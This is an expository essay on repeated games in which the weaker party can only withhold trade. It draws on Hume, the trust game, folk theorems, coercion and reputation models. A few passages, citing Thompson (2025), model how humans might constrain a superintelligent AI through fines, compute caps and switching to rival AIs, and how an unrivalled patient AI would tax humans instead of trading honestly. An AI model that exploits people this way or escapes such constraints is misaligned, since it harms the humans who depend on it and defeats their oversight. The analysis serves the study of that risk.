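# Repeated-Game Cooperation When the Weaker Party Cannot Punish Defection

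## The problem and the basic game

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a repeated game is one in which the same parties face the same decision round after round. Each side usually cooperates because the other could punish it for cheating. When only one side can punish, the stronger party can cheat without suffering harm in return, and the weaker party can respond only by withholding, which means refusing future trade, labour or output. A foreign company that has built a mine can be the weaker party in its dealings with the country's government, and humans might one day be the weaker party in dealings with AI systems far more capable than themselves.

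### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an early statement of the problem in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among humans that could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought our humanity would oblige us to treat such creatures gently, but justice would not bind us toward them at all. They could have no property that we had to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

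Hume held that the rules of justice, such as those on property and promise-keeping, exist because they are useful. He tested the idea by imagining circumstances in which they would not be. Where everything is abundant, nobody needs property. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive, and nobody calls it a crime. The rules also lose their use when one party is vastly stronger than the other, because the strong can take what they like without suffering any inconvenience and so gain nothing from a rule against taking.

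*Hume on Resentment* (Baier, 1980) reads the passage as adding a condition for justice, a rough equality of power, to the moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness Hume had already required. Baier also noticed how social the relation still looks, since the creatures understand orders, hand things over and resent having to. On Baier's charitable reading, Hume means that the rules of the strong might happen to cover the weak, but the weak cannot depend on it.

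Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that Hume's duties of humanity, such as a father's duty to care for his children, can be as strict as his duties of justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, worries that although people can feel for almost any creature that suffers, they mostly act for those close to them. Zagorac's worry is more pressing for someone judging a bargain, because the weak party cannot enforce even a strict duty of gentle usage.

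Hume thought animals fit his description of the powerless, but in his two human examples the weak side had more standing or leverage than the strong side supposed. He said Europeans had only been "tempted" to imagine themselves so far above the native peoples of the Americas, and women could commonly break the tyranny that men set up over them. Zagorac also cites the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that humans could themselves be the weak species if they met one with more advanced technology.

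Hume's creatures are an extreme case, though. If they grew food that their masters wanted, and could stop growing it, then mistreating them would inconvenience the masters. Hume had already described a penalty of this kind in *Of the obligation of promises*, part of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each would gain from the other's help. But neither has any kindness for the other, and whoever helps first must trust the other to return the favour, so each works alone and both lose their harvests. Hume argued that promises are the remedy, because a person who makes one accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it. His neighbours punish him without force, by refusing to deal with him. Hume had in mind farmers of roughly equal strength, and it is much less clear that the same penalty can restrain a party that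 has nothing else to fear.

### One round of the trust game

A small game with made-up numbers shows the difficulty precisely. The weak party moves first and decides whether to trade. If it trades, the strong party either honours the deal or cheats.

| What happens | Weak party gets | Strong party gets |
|---|---|---|
| The weak party stays out | 0 | 0 |
| The weak party trades and the strong party honours the deal | 1 | 2 |
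| The weak party trades and the strong party cheats | −1 | 6 |

Economists call this a trust game. Kreps (1990) used one between a buyer and a seller in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. The game amounts to a one-sided prisoner's dilemma because only one player is tempted to cheat.

If the parties play a single round, the weak party stays out. Once the weak party has traded, the strong party gets 2 by trading honestly or 6 by cheating, so it cheats. The weak party expects this, so it chooses 0 from staying out over −1 from trading. Both end with 0, although an honest trade would have left both better off. The strong party can't change this by promising to trade honestly, because it would still get more by cheating.

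The strong party's freedom to cheat leaves it worse off. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) analyses a general version of this game and works out what the strong party could earn if it could commit itself in advance. With the numbers above, the weak party is willing to trade as long as it expects honest treatment at least half the time. A strong party that could commit to honouring exactly half its deals would average 4 a round. If it could commit only to complete honesty, it would get 2. Without any way to commit, it gets 0. The strong party may therefore have selfish reasons to look for ways to commit itself, and a weak party offered such a commitment need not assume it is a trick.

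### What repetition adds

The two parties now play the same round, called the stage game, repeatedly and with no fixed end. Future payoffs usually count for less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ at 0.9, honest trade forever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20 to the strong party, but with δ at 0.5 it is worth only 4. A low δ can reflect impatience or a real chance that there will be no next round.

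The weak party can use this future as leverage. Under the strategy called grim trigger, it trades until the first betrayal and then never trades again. A strong party facing grim trigger compares the stream of honest trade with a single payoff of 6 followed by nothing. At a δ of 0.9 it keeps its word, because 20 is more than 6. At 0.5 it cheats. (The break-even point in this game is a δ of two-thirds.)

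Such an arrangement is stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the single round, "trade" paired with "honour" is not an equilibrium, because the strong party gains 4 by switching to cheating. "Stay out" paired with "cheat if trusted" is an equilibrium. Sugden's reconstruction of Hume's theory centres on the same condition, that a rule of justice can last among self-interested people only if each prefers to follow it when the rest do.

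Subgame perfection is a stricter condition, requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. This matters for a party whose only weapon is a threat. Suppose the weak party plays grim trigger, and the strong party would honour every later deal even after a betrayal. If δ is high enough, neither party gains by changing its strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But after a betrayal, the weak party would do better to resume trading and earn 1 a round than to stay out and earn 0. It would not want to carry out its threat to stop for good, so the pair is not subgame-perfect. Now suppose instead that the strong party, having cheated once, would cheat again whenever it was trusted. Staying out is then the weak party's best reply, because 0 beats −1. The strong party has no reason to reform either, since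 under grim trigger no amount of later honesty brings the trade back. This second pair of strategies is subgame-perfect.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with showing that patient enough players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than a one-round equilibrium. The players agree to return to that equilibrium forever after anyone cheats. The folk theorem also covers harsher punishments. In the trust game, the one-round equilibrium is no trade, so the weak party returns to it by withholding. In this game at least, the weak party's only threat is therefore one it could sensibly carry out.

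The arrangement fails if both sides know which round is last. If it is round ten, the strong party will cheat in that round, so the weak party will not trade in it. The strong party then has no future trade to lose by cheating in round nine, so it would cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the same collapse in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and add that people in long but finite games often cooperate anyway. One explanation they discuss is that a little doubt about the other side's motives can be enough to sustain cooperation.

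### Harming, withholding and leaving

Game theorists tend to call anything that makes cheating unprofitable a "punishment". The word covers three different acts, and a weak party may be able to do only one of them.

Inflicting harm means pushing the strong party below what it would have had if the two had never dealt. If the weak party could impose a fine of 3, the strong party would end a round at −3. Withholding can only take the strong party back to 0, and it leaves the weak party at 0 as well. Leaving for another partner also takes the old partner to 0, but the weak party goes on earning, say, 1 a round from an honest rival. A threat to leave is therefore much easier to believe than a threat to withhold, because the weak party gives up nothing by leaving, provided it has a rival to go to. The strong party loses nothing in either case if it can replace the weak party immediately.

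*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) separately considers three ways humans could protect themselves from a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every task. While the AI is still weak enough to punish, a government can fine it or cap its electricity and computing power. Once it is too strong for that, humans might still move some of their production to a rival AI. Thompson has them play a grim trigger strategy, in which they leave permanently after one outright theft. Without a long-term relationship to protect them, humans can still limit production to what they need to live on. This leaves little to steal, so an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Paying in advance reverses the roles in the trust game, since the strong party now moves first and the weak party could keep the money without producing anything in return.

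### Keeping a bargain and limiting the take

A strong party may treat a weak one moderately for years without keeping any bargain. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a "stationary bandit" who settles down, monopolises theft and turns it into regular taxes. The stationary bandit takes less than everything because he wants people to keep producing, and he may provide peace and public goods for the same reason. His restraint lasts as long as he expects to stay, because if he expects a short reign, he gains more by confiscating any asset that is worth more to him now than the taxes it would yield before he goes.

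Thompson's model of an AI with no rivals has the same structure. The AI can trade with humans, tax them (take part of their output and give nothing back), or take everything. A patient AI limits itself to taxing, but no amount of patience makes it trade honestly, because it gets more from each round of taxing than from a round of trading, and people keep producing either way.

In the trust game the strong party gets nothing unless the weak party chooses to trade, but Thompson's taxed humans have no such choice. So a long record of moderate treatment is poor evidence that a strong party keeps its word, unless the weak party was free to refuse throughout. The two cases also usually differ in whether the weak party would be better off if the strong party went away. In an honoured trade, the weak party would lose 1 a round. A taxed population would usually gain, though Olson's bandit is a less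 clear case, because his subjects might just face roving bandits again.

### What to check

The numbers in the trust game are friendly to the weak party. It faces a single opponent, knows at once when it has been cheated, and survives every betrayal with its power to refuse intact. Real bargains are seldom so kind, and anyone judging whether a strong party will keep one should check the following, roughly in this order:

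1. Can the weak party do the strong party any harm, and how much?
2. Is the trade that the strong party would lose worth more to it than the gain from cheating?
3. Would the weak party really stop trading after a betrayal, even if going back looked profitable?
4. If the weak party is really many separate traders, would they stop together?
5. Which side can find another partner, and how quickly?
6. What happens once the weak party has committed assets that it cannot withdraw? The strong party may then prefer seizure, which means taking the assets outright, and that can end the game before any refusal to trade has had time to hurt.
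7. Can the two sides choose terms that leave less to take at any one moment?

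## Measuring the harm the weaker side can do

A weak party that can only withhold still does some harm, because the strong party loses the trade. Game theorists measure this kind of power with the minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. The others choose whatever is worst for player i, and player i, knowing their choice, makes the best of it. In symbols, the minmax value is

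mᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ]

where aᵢ is what player i does, a₋ᵢ is what everyone else does, and uᵢ is player i's payoff for the round. The calculation runs from the inside out. For each thing the others might do, find player i's best reply and what it pays, then take the smallest of those payoffs.

No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax value on average, however long the game lasts. A player who knows the others' strategies knows what they will do in every round, so it can make its best reply each time and get at least that much (Ray 2006, *Repeated Games*).

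### Three small games

In Ray's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Player 1's best reply is always to defect, which gets them 3 if player 2 cooperates and 1 if player 2 defects. Player 1's minmax value is the smaller of these, 1, and by symmetry so is player 2's.

The trust game works the same way. If the weak party stays out, the strong party gets 0 whatever it had planned. If the weak party trades, the strong party does best by cheating, which earns it 6. The strong party's minmax value is the lower of these payoffs, 0. If the strong party is going to honour the deal, the weak party does best by trading and gets 1. If the strong party is going to cheat, the weak party does best by staying out and gets 0. The weak party's minmax value is therefore also 0.

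Somewhat surprisingly, the weaker party in the trust game can do more harm than either side in the prisoner's dilemma. By staying away, it can cut the strong party's honest earnings from 2 to 0, while each side in the prisoner's dilemma can cut the other's earnings only from 2 to 1. Staying away is a serious threat when the strong party has no alternative. The strong party's minmax value would fall below 0 only if the weaker party could impose a loss, such as a fine.

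Now give the strong party one more move. When the weak party stays out, the strong party may leave it alone or seize what it has produced for its own use. Seizure pays the strong party some amount s, between 0 and 6, and costs the weak party 0.5. (That is less than the weak party loses when it trades and the strong party cheats, because trading puts more of its goods within reach.)

| What happens | Weak party gets | Strong party gets |
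|---|---|---|
| The weak party stays out and the strong party leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |
| The weak party stays out and the strong party seizes | −0.5 | s |
| The weak party trades and the strong party honours the deal | 1 | 2 |
| The weak party trades and the strong party cheats | −1 | 6 |

If the weak party trades, the strong party can get 6 by cheating. If the weak party stays out, the trade ends, but the strong party can still get s by seizing. The smaller payoff is s, so the strong party's minmax value has risen from 0 to s. The weak party's minmax value has fallen to −0.5, because a strong party that always takes what it can leaves the weak party a choice between −1 and −0.5.

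### What the folk theorem guarantees

By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can, under certain conditions, sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax values. Fudenberg and Maskin let players mix outcomes across rounds, so a bargain in which the strong party honours three deals in four is feasible, as is one in which it honours them all.

The oldest version only asks for a Nash equilibrium, and its proof is short. Pick the payoffs to be sustained and have everyone take the actions that produce them. If some player departs from the plan, the others hold that player to its minmax value forever. The player gains once from departing and then loses in every later round, so with δ close enough to 1 the losses outweigh the gain. (The proof assumes that the same parties stay in the game throughout, and short-run players need a different minmax calculation.)

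In the trust game, the average payoffs that patient players can sustain, with the weak party's listed first, fill the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4), except for points where either party gets exactly 0. Honest trade gives (1, 2), the best point for the weak party. Patient players can also sustain a bargain near (0, 4), where the strong party cheats in almost half the rounds and the weak party barely gains from trading. Ray complains that the theorem ends up "explaining too much". This limits its use to a weak party, because it shows that honest treatment is possible without showing that it is likely.

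Multiplying the discounted total by (1 − δ) gives a per-round average, so a single gain can be compared with a steady income, and 2 in every round averages 2. A strong party that cheats once and then seizes in every later round averages 6(1 − δ) + δs. Honest trade averages 2, so the strong party stays honest only if δ is at least 4/(6 − s), a threshold that increases as s rises.

| Seizure pays the strong party (s) | Limit on what a bargain can give the weak party | Share of deals honoured at that limit | δ needed for complete honesty |
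|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | all | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | all | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1 | all | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.5 | three in four | impossible |
| 4 | 0 | half | impossible |
| 5 | −0.5 | one in four | impossible |

Honest trade requires more and more patience as s approaches 2, and once s reaches 2, no amount of patience can sustain it. If the only choices are honest trade and no trade, no bargain is then possible. If the parties can settle for partial honesty, some bargains survive until s reaches 5, on terms that worsen as s rises. When s is between 4 and 5, these bargains resemble protection money, because the weak party does better than under seizure but worse than if the strong party did not exist.

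The folk theorem therefore still holds when one side is weak, for s = 5 as well as for s = 0, but its guarantee narrows to bargains that give the strong party more than its outside option. The outside option is what the strong party gets each round when the two sides do not trade. Anyone judging such a bargain should estimate its value before asking how patient or well-meaning the strong party is.

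It also matters whether the strong party can seize repeatedly. If it can seize only once, because it takes everything and ends the game, a haul worth 15 is worth the same as an income of 15(1 − δ) a round, which is 1.5 when δ is 0.9 but only 0.15 when δ is 0.99. The strong party's patience therefore protects the weak party from being looted once, but not from a strong party that can take the same amount every round. This is why Thompson's patient AI with no rivals kept taxing people and never traded honestly.

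### Why anyone would carry out the punishment

In the Nash version, players threaten to hold a cheat to its minmax value forever, but carrying out that threat may hurt the punisher badly. Fudenberg and Maskin give a two-player example in which one player can hold the other to 0 only by accepting a payoff of −2 in every round. Such a threat won't deter cheating unless the punisher has some reason to carry it out.

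Earlier theorists gave the punisher a reason to keep punishing by threatening it as well. If it stopped too early, the other player would punish it, and a further threat would enforce that punishment, and so on. This works when players do not discount the future, but Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail when they do. In their example, each penalty has to last longer than the one it enforces, but distant rounds count for so little that lengthening a penalty eventually adds almost nothing to it.

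In Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), players respond to a betrayal by returning to a one-round equilibrium. Each player is already making its best reply there, so nobody needs an extra incentive to punish. Friedman claimed only that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that they are also subgame-perfect. The guarantee is narrower, however, because in many games the one-round equilibrium gives players well above their minmax values, and the result does not cover agreements with payoffs between the two.

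Friedman's version leaves out no payoffs in the three games above, so it is as strong there as any other version. In each game, the equilibrium gives both players exactly their minmax values. Mutual defection gives each prisoner 1, and no trade gives both sides of the trust game 0. In the seizure game, the weak party stays out and the strong party seizes.

For games where it is weaker, Fudenberg and Maskin prove a fuller theorem. With two players and enough patience, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax values. Their strategies go as follows:

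1. Both players keep to the agreed actions until someone departs from them.
2. After a departure, each holds the other to its minmax value for a fixed number of rounds.
3. If either player departs during the punishment, the punishment starts again from its first round.
4. Once the punishment has run its course, both return to the agreed actions.

The punishment must last enough rounds to wipe out the gain from cheating, but few enough that enduring it and then resuming the bargain is better than receiving one's minmax value forever. When the discount factor δ is near 1, some number of rounds meets both conditions.

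This also explains why a player would punish even when punishing hurts it. A player who stops punishing early can get no more than its minmax value in that round, because the other side is still holding it to that value. Stopping early also restarts the punishment and delays the better rounds that follow.

The method does not extend to three or more players, since they may not all be able to hold each other to their minmax values at once. Fudenberg and Maskin instead give the punishers a small reward afterwards, which requires that players' payoffs can vary independently. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs. Each has a minmax value of 0, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than a quarter, because any reward for the punishers would also reward the defector. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes a later improvement that requires only that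 no two players have the same interests.

### When staying away is the worst one can do

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that when players discount the future, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the threat of switching to it is the only punishment needed for that player. If that threat cannot sustain a given pattern of play, no other threat can, so a weak party cannot get more out of its position by devising a cleverer schedule of threats. The punishment can be the same for every offence, large or small, and the threat of restarting it can deter a player from resisting it.

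Ray works through an example of Abreu's in which harsher threats sustain cooperation at lower values of δ. Two firms each choose low, medium or high output. If both choose low they earn 10 each, but either could earn 15 for one round by switching to medium. In the one-round equilibrium both choose medium and earn 7. A threat to return to that equilibrium forever keeps output low only if δ is at least 5/8. If the firms instead threaten to both choose high output for one round, losing 15 each, before returning to low, δ need only be at least 3/5. A threat to hold the cheat to 0 forever works if δ is at least 8/15.

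The weak party in the trust game has no such range of threats. Staying away holds the strong party to its minmax value, and no equilibrium can give the strong party less. If δ is below two-thirds, no refusal to trade, whatever its timing or length, can sustain complete honesty. If δ is above two-thirds, refusing ever to trade again is as strong a threat as any, provided the weak party would keep refusing even when both sides could gain by resuming.

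Abreu's result applies to games in which players choose simultaneously within each round, whereas the parties to the trust game move in turn. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, construct games with turns in which a single punishment per player is not enough. This happens when a player has to retaliate within the same round at a loss, as when an established firm fights a new rival. The firm needs a later reward for fighting, and the right reward depends on what the rival did. The trust game avoids this problem because the strong party moves last, so the weak party can respond to cheating only in the next round.

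### When refusing is dangerous

The analysis so far has assumed that the weaker party can refuse and survive. Forced labour removes that assumption. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) quotes the International Labour Organization's 1930 definition of forced labour, which covers work exacted "under the menace of any penalty". *50 million people in modern slavery* (UN News, 2022) reports an estimate of 28 million people in forced labour in 2021.

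In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer offers a worker terms and at the same time chooses how much to spend on "guns", a term that covers guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and actual guns. If the worker refuses, she gets her outside option minus the harm the guns do her, and the employer loses everything he hoped to gain from her. Coercion works by making refusal worse for the worker than accepting.

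CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives a numerical example. Bruno owns land and forces Angela to work it. In eight hours she produces 46 bushels of grain. He takes 31 and leaves her 15, just enough to make her no worse off than if she disobeyed and risked death. When the law forbids force and Angela can safely refuse, she works the same hours and produces the same harvest, but each of them gets 23 bushels. Being able to refuse safely gains her 8 bushels, even though Bruno would already have got nothing if she had refused under force.

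Judging a bargain therefore requires the weak party's minmax value as well as the strong party's. Suppose that in the original trust game the strong party beats anyone who stays out, which lowers the weak party's payoff by 2 and leaves the strong party's unchanged. The strong party's minmax value is still 0, but the weak party's falls from 0 to −1, because it now does better by trading and being cheated than by staying out. In a single round, the weak party trades and the strong party cheats, getting 6.

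Friedman's version of the folk theorem doesn't apply here, because the one-round equilibrium already gives the strong party more than honest trade would. The two-player theorem still applies, and it describes something like a strike. Suppose δ is 0.9 and, after a betrayal, the weak party refuses for three rounds, taking a beating in each, before honest trade resumes. The strong party would get about 19.1 in total by cheating once and sitting through the strike, but 20 by staying honest, so it stays honest. At the start of a strike, the weak party's future is worth about 1.9, but it would be worth only about 0.7 if the weak party gave in for a round and had to begin again, so it holds out.

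This equilibrium is mathematically sound but an unreliable guide to real situations. The same game has another equilibrium in which the weak party works every round while the strong party cheats every round, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the strike instead. The model also assumes that the weak party survives any number of beatings, while Angela faces death the first time she disobeys. And if the strong party could get the work done however much the weak party resisted, the game would again be the seizure game with s at 6, in which no bargain is possible. Real coercion seldom reaches that point. CORE Econ lists slowdowns, theft and escape among the ways forced labourers have resisted.

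Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that more productive employers use more coercion, so a worker is worse off where his labor is more valuable. An employer who wants a lot of effort has to pay for good results often, and force lets him avoid some of those payments. A better outside option does protect workers in the model, because they then put in less effort and employers gain less from coercing them. Coercion also works badly where a job needs skills that are useful only to one employer, because workers who expect coercion don't bother to acquire those skills.

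## Weighing the gain from cheating against the trade that would be lost

Even when a weak party can refuse safely, refusing protects it only if the strong party would lose more from the end of the trade than it would gain by cheating. That depends on the strong party's payoff from cheating (C), its payoff from honouring the deal (H), its outside option (O) and its discount factor (δ).

### The patience condition

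Suppose the weak party never trades again after a betrayal. A strong party that always honours its deals gets H in every round. A strong party that cheats gets C once and O in every later round, which averages (1 − δ)C + δO. Honouring is at least as good when H is no smaller than that average, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (C − H) / (C − O)

In the trust game C is 6 and H is 2, so the thresholds are the same as in the seizure game, 0.67 with an outside option of 0 and 0.89 with one of 1.5. A second supplier that pays the strong party 1.5 a round weakens the threat of losing the trade as much as the same income from seizure would.

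By cheating, the strong party gains C − H once but loses H − O in every later round. Losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 9 when δ is 0.9. With no outside option, the strong party would lose 2 a round, equivalent to 18 today, to gain 4. With an outside option of 1.5, it would lose only 0.5 a round, equivalent to 4.5 today, so it barely stays honest. With an outside option of 2, it would lose nothing, so it would cheat however patient it was.

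A large payoff from cheating is less of an obstacle to cooperation than a good outside option. If cheating paid 22 rather than 6, the threshold for δ would rise to 0.91. For any finite payoff from cheating, some δ below 1 is high enough to deter it, as long as honest trade pays more than no trade.

The length of a round also matters. A strong party that discounts at 5% a year has a δ of about 0.95 if the parties trade every year, but only 0.61 if they trade once a decade. In the trust game, it would honour the deal if they traded every year and cheat if they traded once a decade, although it is equally patient in both cases.

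### Why honesty has to be profitable

Under this condition, a weak party that bargains hard can lead the strong party to cheat. If the weak party improves its terms until honest trade is worth only 1 to the strong party, while cheating is still worth 6, the threshold for δ rises from 0.67 to 0.83. A strong party with a δ of 0.75 would have kept the original bargain but will break the new one.

Economists have analyzed this tradeoff for customers who can respond to a bad seller only by shopping elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied a whole market of sellers, rather than the one buyer and one seller in Kreps (1990), with no courts to enforce promises. They assumed that customers communicate so well that if a firm sells one of them shoddy goods, every customer knows by the next period and none buys high-quality goods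 from it again.

Even so, firms cheat if the price just covers the cost of good quality. An honest firm then earns no more than its resources could earn elsewhere, so it loses nothing if its customers leave. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, which they can check before buying. Klein and Leffler's remedy is a price high enough that the future profits from honesty are worth more than the gain from cheating once. They cite Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

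Shapiro calculated the premium, first in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and then in the published *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let c(q) be the cost of making the promised quality, c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality the seller could get away with, and r the interest rate per round. The price must be

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

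This is the patience condition again, with an outside option of 0. The bracket is the one-time gain from cheating, and the premium is what an honest seller earns per round. If a good item costs 10 to make, a shoddy one costs 4 and interest is 5%, the seller must get 10.30. Cheating saves the seller 6 once, while honest trade earns 0.30 every round, which at 5% interest is also worth 6.

In Shapiro's model, new sellers don't undercut the premium because customers pay a newcomer only 4, the price of a shoddy item, until it has proved itself. The newcomer loses 6 on its first good item, and the premium just repays that loss. In Klein and Leffler's version, competing firms use up the premium by investing in assets that have no value outside the business, such as advertising. These investments also show customers how much the firm would lose by cheating. A minimum quality standard can lower the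 premium. If the law raised the cost of the worst permitted item from 4 to 7, the seller would need a premium of only 0.15 above cost.

Klein and Leffler assume that the government stops outright theft and that customers choose freely whom to deal with. Without that protection, a high price isn't enough to deter cheating, because the seller could take the customers' money even after they had left. They also assume that a disgraced firm can't restore its outside option by reopening in the same industry under a new name.

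A strong party that will soon be gone has no future profits to lose, but it may own something that outlasts it. In Kreps's example, a seller who is in business for one round buys a trading name and resells it afterwards, at the same price if he has not abused it. With the trust game's numbers, cheating gains him 4, so he stays honest if he can resell the name for more than 4. The name has that value only because later customers refuse to deal with an abused name.

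### Cheating that is hard to detect

So far the weak party has learned of every betrayal at once. Suppose instead that it notices each betrayal with probability d, and never mistakes honesty for cheating. The expected loss from each betrayal shrinks in proportion to d, while the gain stays the same, so the strong party stays honest only if

d(H − O) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ C − H

In the trust game with a δ of 0.9, the weak party must catch at least two in nine betrayals. That is fairly undemanding, but with an outside option of 1.5, the weak party would have to catch eight in nine.

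Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If the weak party discovers the cheating only after three rounds, the strong party collects about 16.3 and then nothing, which is less than the 20 from honest trade. If discovery takes four rounds, cheating brings in 20.6, so the bargain fails. Shapiro finds that slow or unlikely detection has the same effect on prices as a higher interest rate. When customers have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing the true quality, the premium in the earlier example rises from 0.30 to 3.

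False alarms are a separate problem, because the weak party then has to punish a strong party that may be honest. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, give an example in which a long-run player earns 2 a round if it behaves well and its customers trust it, but could get 3 by shirking. Customers see only a good or a bad result. Good behaviour produces a good result with probability p, and shirking does so with a lower probability q. If customers know what the player wants, the most that even a very patient player can average is

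2 − (1 − p)/(p − q)

This holds when 2p is greater than 1 + q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the limit is 1.83. If the results are less informative, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.4, the limit falls to 1.5. The player loses the difference because customers must sometimes withdraw their trust after a bad result, even when bad luck caused it. Otherwise, the player would shirk every time.

### When each trader deals only once

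The strong party often deals with a series of weak traders, such as tourists or patients, who each trade with it once. Game theorists call them short-run players. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, start from the fact that these players always choose whatever is best for them in their own round. They won't accept a loss to punish the strong party for cheating, because the benefit would go to later traders.

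Whether cooperation survives depends on who moves first. In a prisoner's dilemma between a short-run and a long-run player, the short-run player will cooperate if it moves first, because the long-run player can answer a betrayal within the same round. If both move at once, or the short-run player moves second, the long-run player can't respond before the round ends, so the short-run player always cheats and the long-run player does too. Two patient long-run players could sustain cooperation in all three versions.

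In the trust game, the weak party moves first, and the strong party then honours the trust or cheats in the same round. Honest trade with a series of one-time traders is therefore possible at the usual threshold of 0.67, as long as every trader knows what happened to the earlier ones. After a betrayal, each trader expects the strong party to cheat again and stays out in its own interest.

But short-run traders can do less harm when harming the strong party lowers their own payoff. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with the following game, in which both sides choose at once. The strong party's payoff is listed first.

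| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| Down | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

The weak side picks the column. It always gets 2 from Left and −1 from Right, so no short-run player ever chooses Right. The worst that short-run players can do to the strong party is choose Left, which holds it to 0, so its minmax value is 0 rather than the −2 that Right would impose. A weak player who stayed in the game might choose Right for a while as a punishment.

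Even that milder punishment requires the strong party to take part. A short-run player prefers Left to Middle only if the strong party plays Down at least half the time, and Down gives the strong party a payoff of −1 against Left. The strong party therefore averages −0.5 or worse during the punishment, and will accept this only if it leads to better rounds afterwards.

With this correction, the folk theorem still holds. Fudenberg and colleagues first suppose that everyone can see how a player randomises. They show that no equilibrium gives a long-run player less than its corrected minmax value, or any payoff that would require short-run players to act against their own interest. They also show that patient long-run players can sustain every payoff that meets both requirements, with an extra condition when there is more than one long-run player.

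The result changes when the short-run players see only the long-run player's action and not the probabilities behind it. In another of the paper's examples, the long-run player does best by mixing two actions equally, which keeps the short-run players cooperating and gives it either 4 or 2, an average of 3. If they see only the action, the long-run player can't average more than 2, however patient it is. Without punishment it would always choose the action that gives it 4, so the short-run players must follow that action with enough punishment to cancel the extra 2.

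In the trust game, the argument rules out an exploitative bargain. The strong party could earn 4 a round by publicly committing to honour half its deals. But if short-run traders can see only its past conduct, it can earn at most 2, the same as it would from complete honesty. A long-run weak party is easier to exploit in this respect, because it might tolerate a betrayal every third round if the other two make up for it. A short-run trader who knew that its own round was the third would stay out.

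### When the strong party can prove itself

The results so far show which outcomes are possible, and these still include no trade. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, narrow the range by assuming that short-run traders see a small chance that the strong party is committed to one particular action whatever happens. An ordinary strong party can then imitate the committed kind. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in every Nash equilibrium, a patient enough strong party gets nearly as much as it could by publicly committing to its best single action.

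The proof limits how often traders can be surprised by honesty. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the strong party always honours its deals, and that, for now, even a trader who stays out can see what the strong party would have done. A trader stays out only if it thinks honesty is less than 50% likely. If it then sees that the strong party would have been honest, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, more than doubles the probability that the strong party always honours its deals. Six such surprises raise that probability from 1% to more than 64%, and from then on everyone trades. At worst, a strong party that always honours its deals earns nothing in its first six rounds and 2 in each round after that. With a δ of 0.99, that averages 1.88, close to the 2 it would get from a public commitment.

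In the real trust game, nobody sees how the strong party would have treated a trader who stayed out. Fudenberg and Levine note that their bound must be weaker when observers cannot tell different strategies apart. In this game the bound guarantees nothing, because there is a Nash equilibrium in which every trader expects to be cheated and stays out. Traders then never see evidence to the contrary, even if the strong party is willing to deal honestly.

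*Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion: joint activities can stop indefinitely because the parties get evidence only by taking part. Better information about past rounds doesn't restart these activities. The parties need evidence that keeps arriving after they stop, which in the trust game could come from the strong party's dealings with someone else.

The strong party also needs enough time. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that in some games a run of bad rounds ends play, as when a firm fails. If the game is likely to end before traders have been surprised often enough, a patient player may never benefit from a good reputation. A government can easily absorb six lost rounds, but they could put a small firm out of business.

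### A known last round

Cooperation unravels backward from the last round when both sides know which round that is. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* shows that in the prisoner's dilemma this happens in every Nash equilibrium, not only the subgame-perfect ones.

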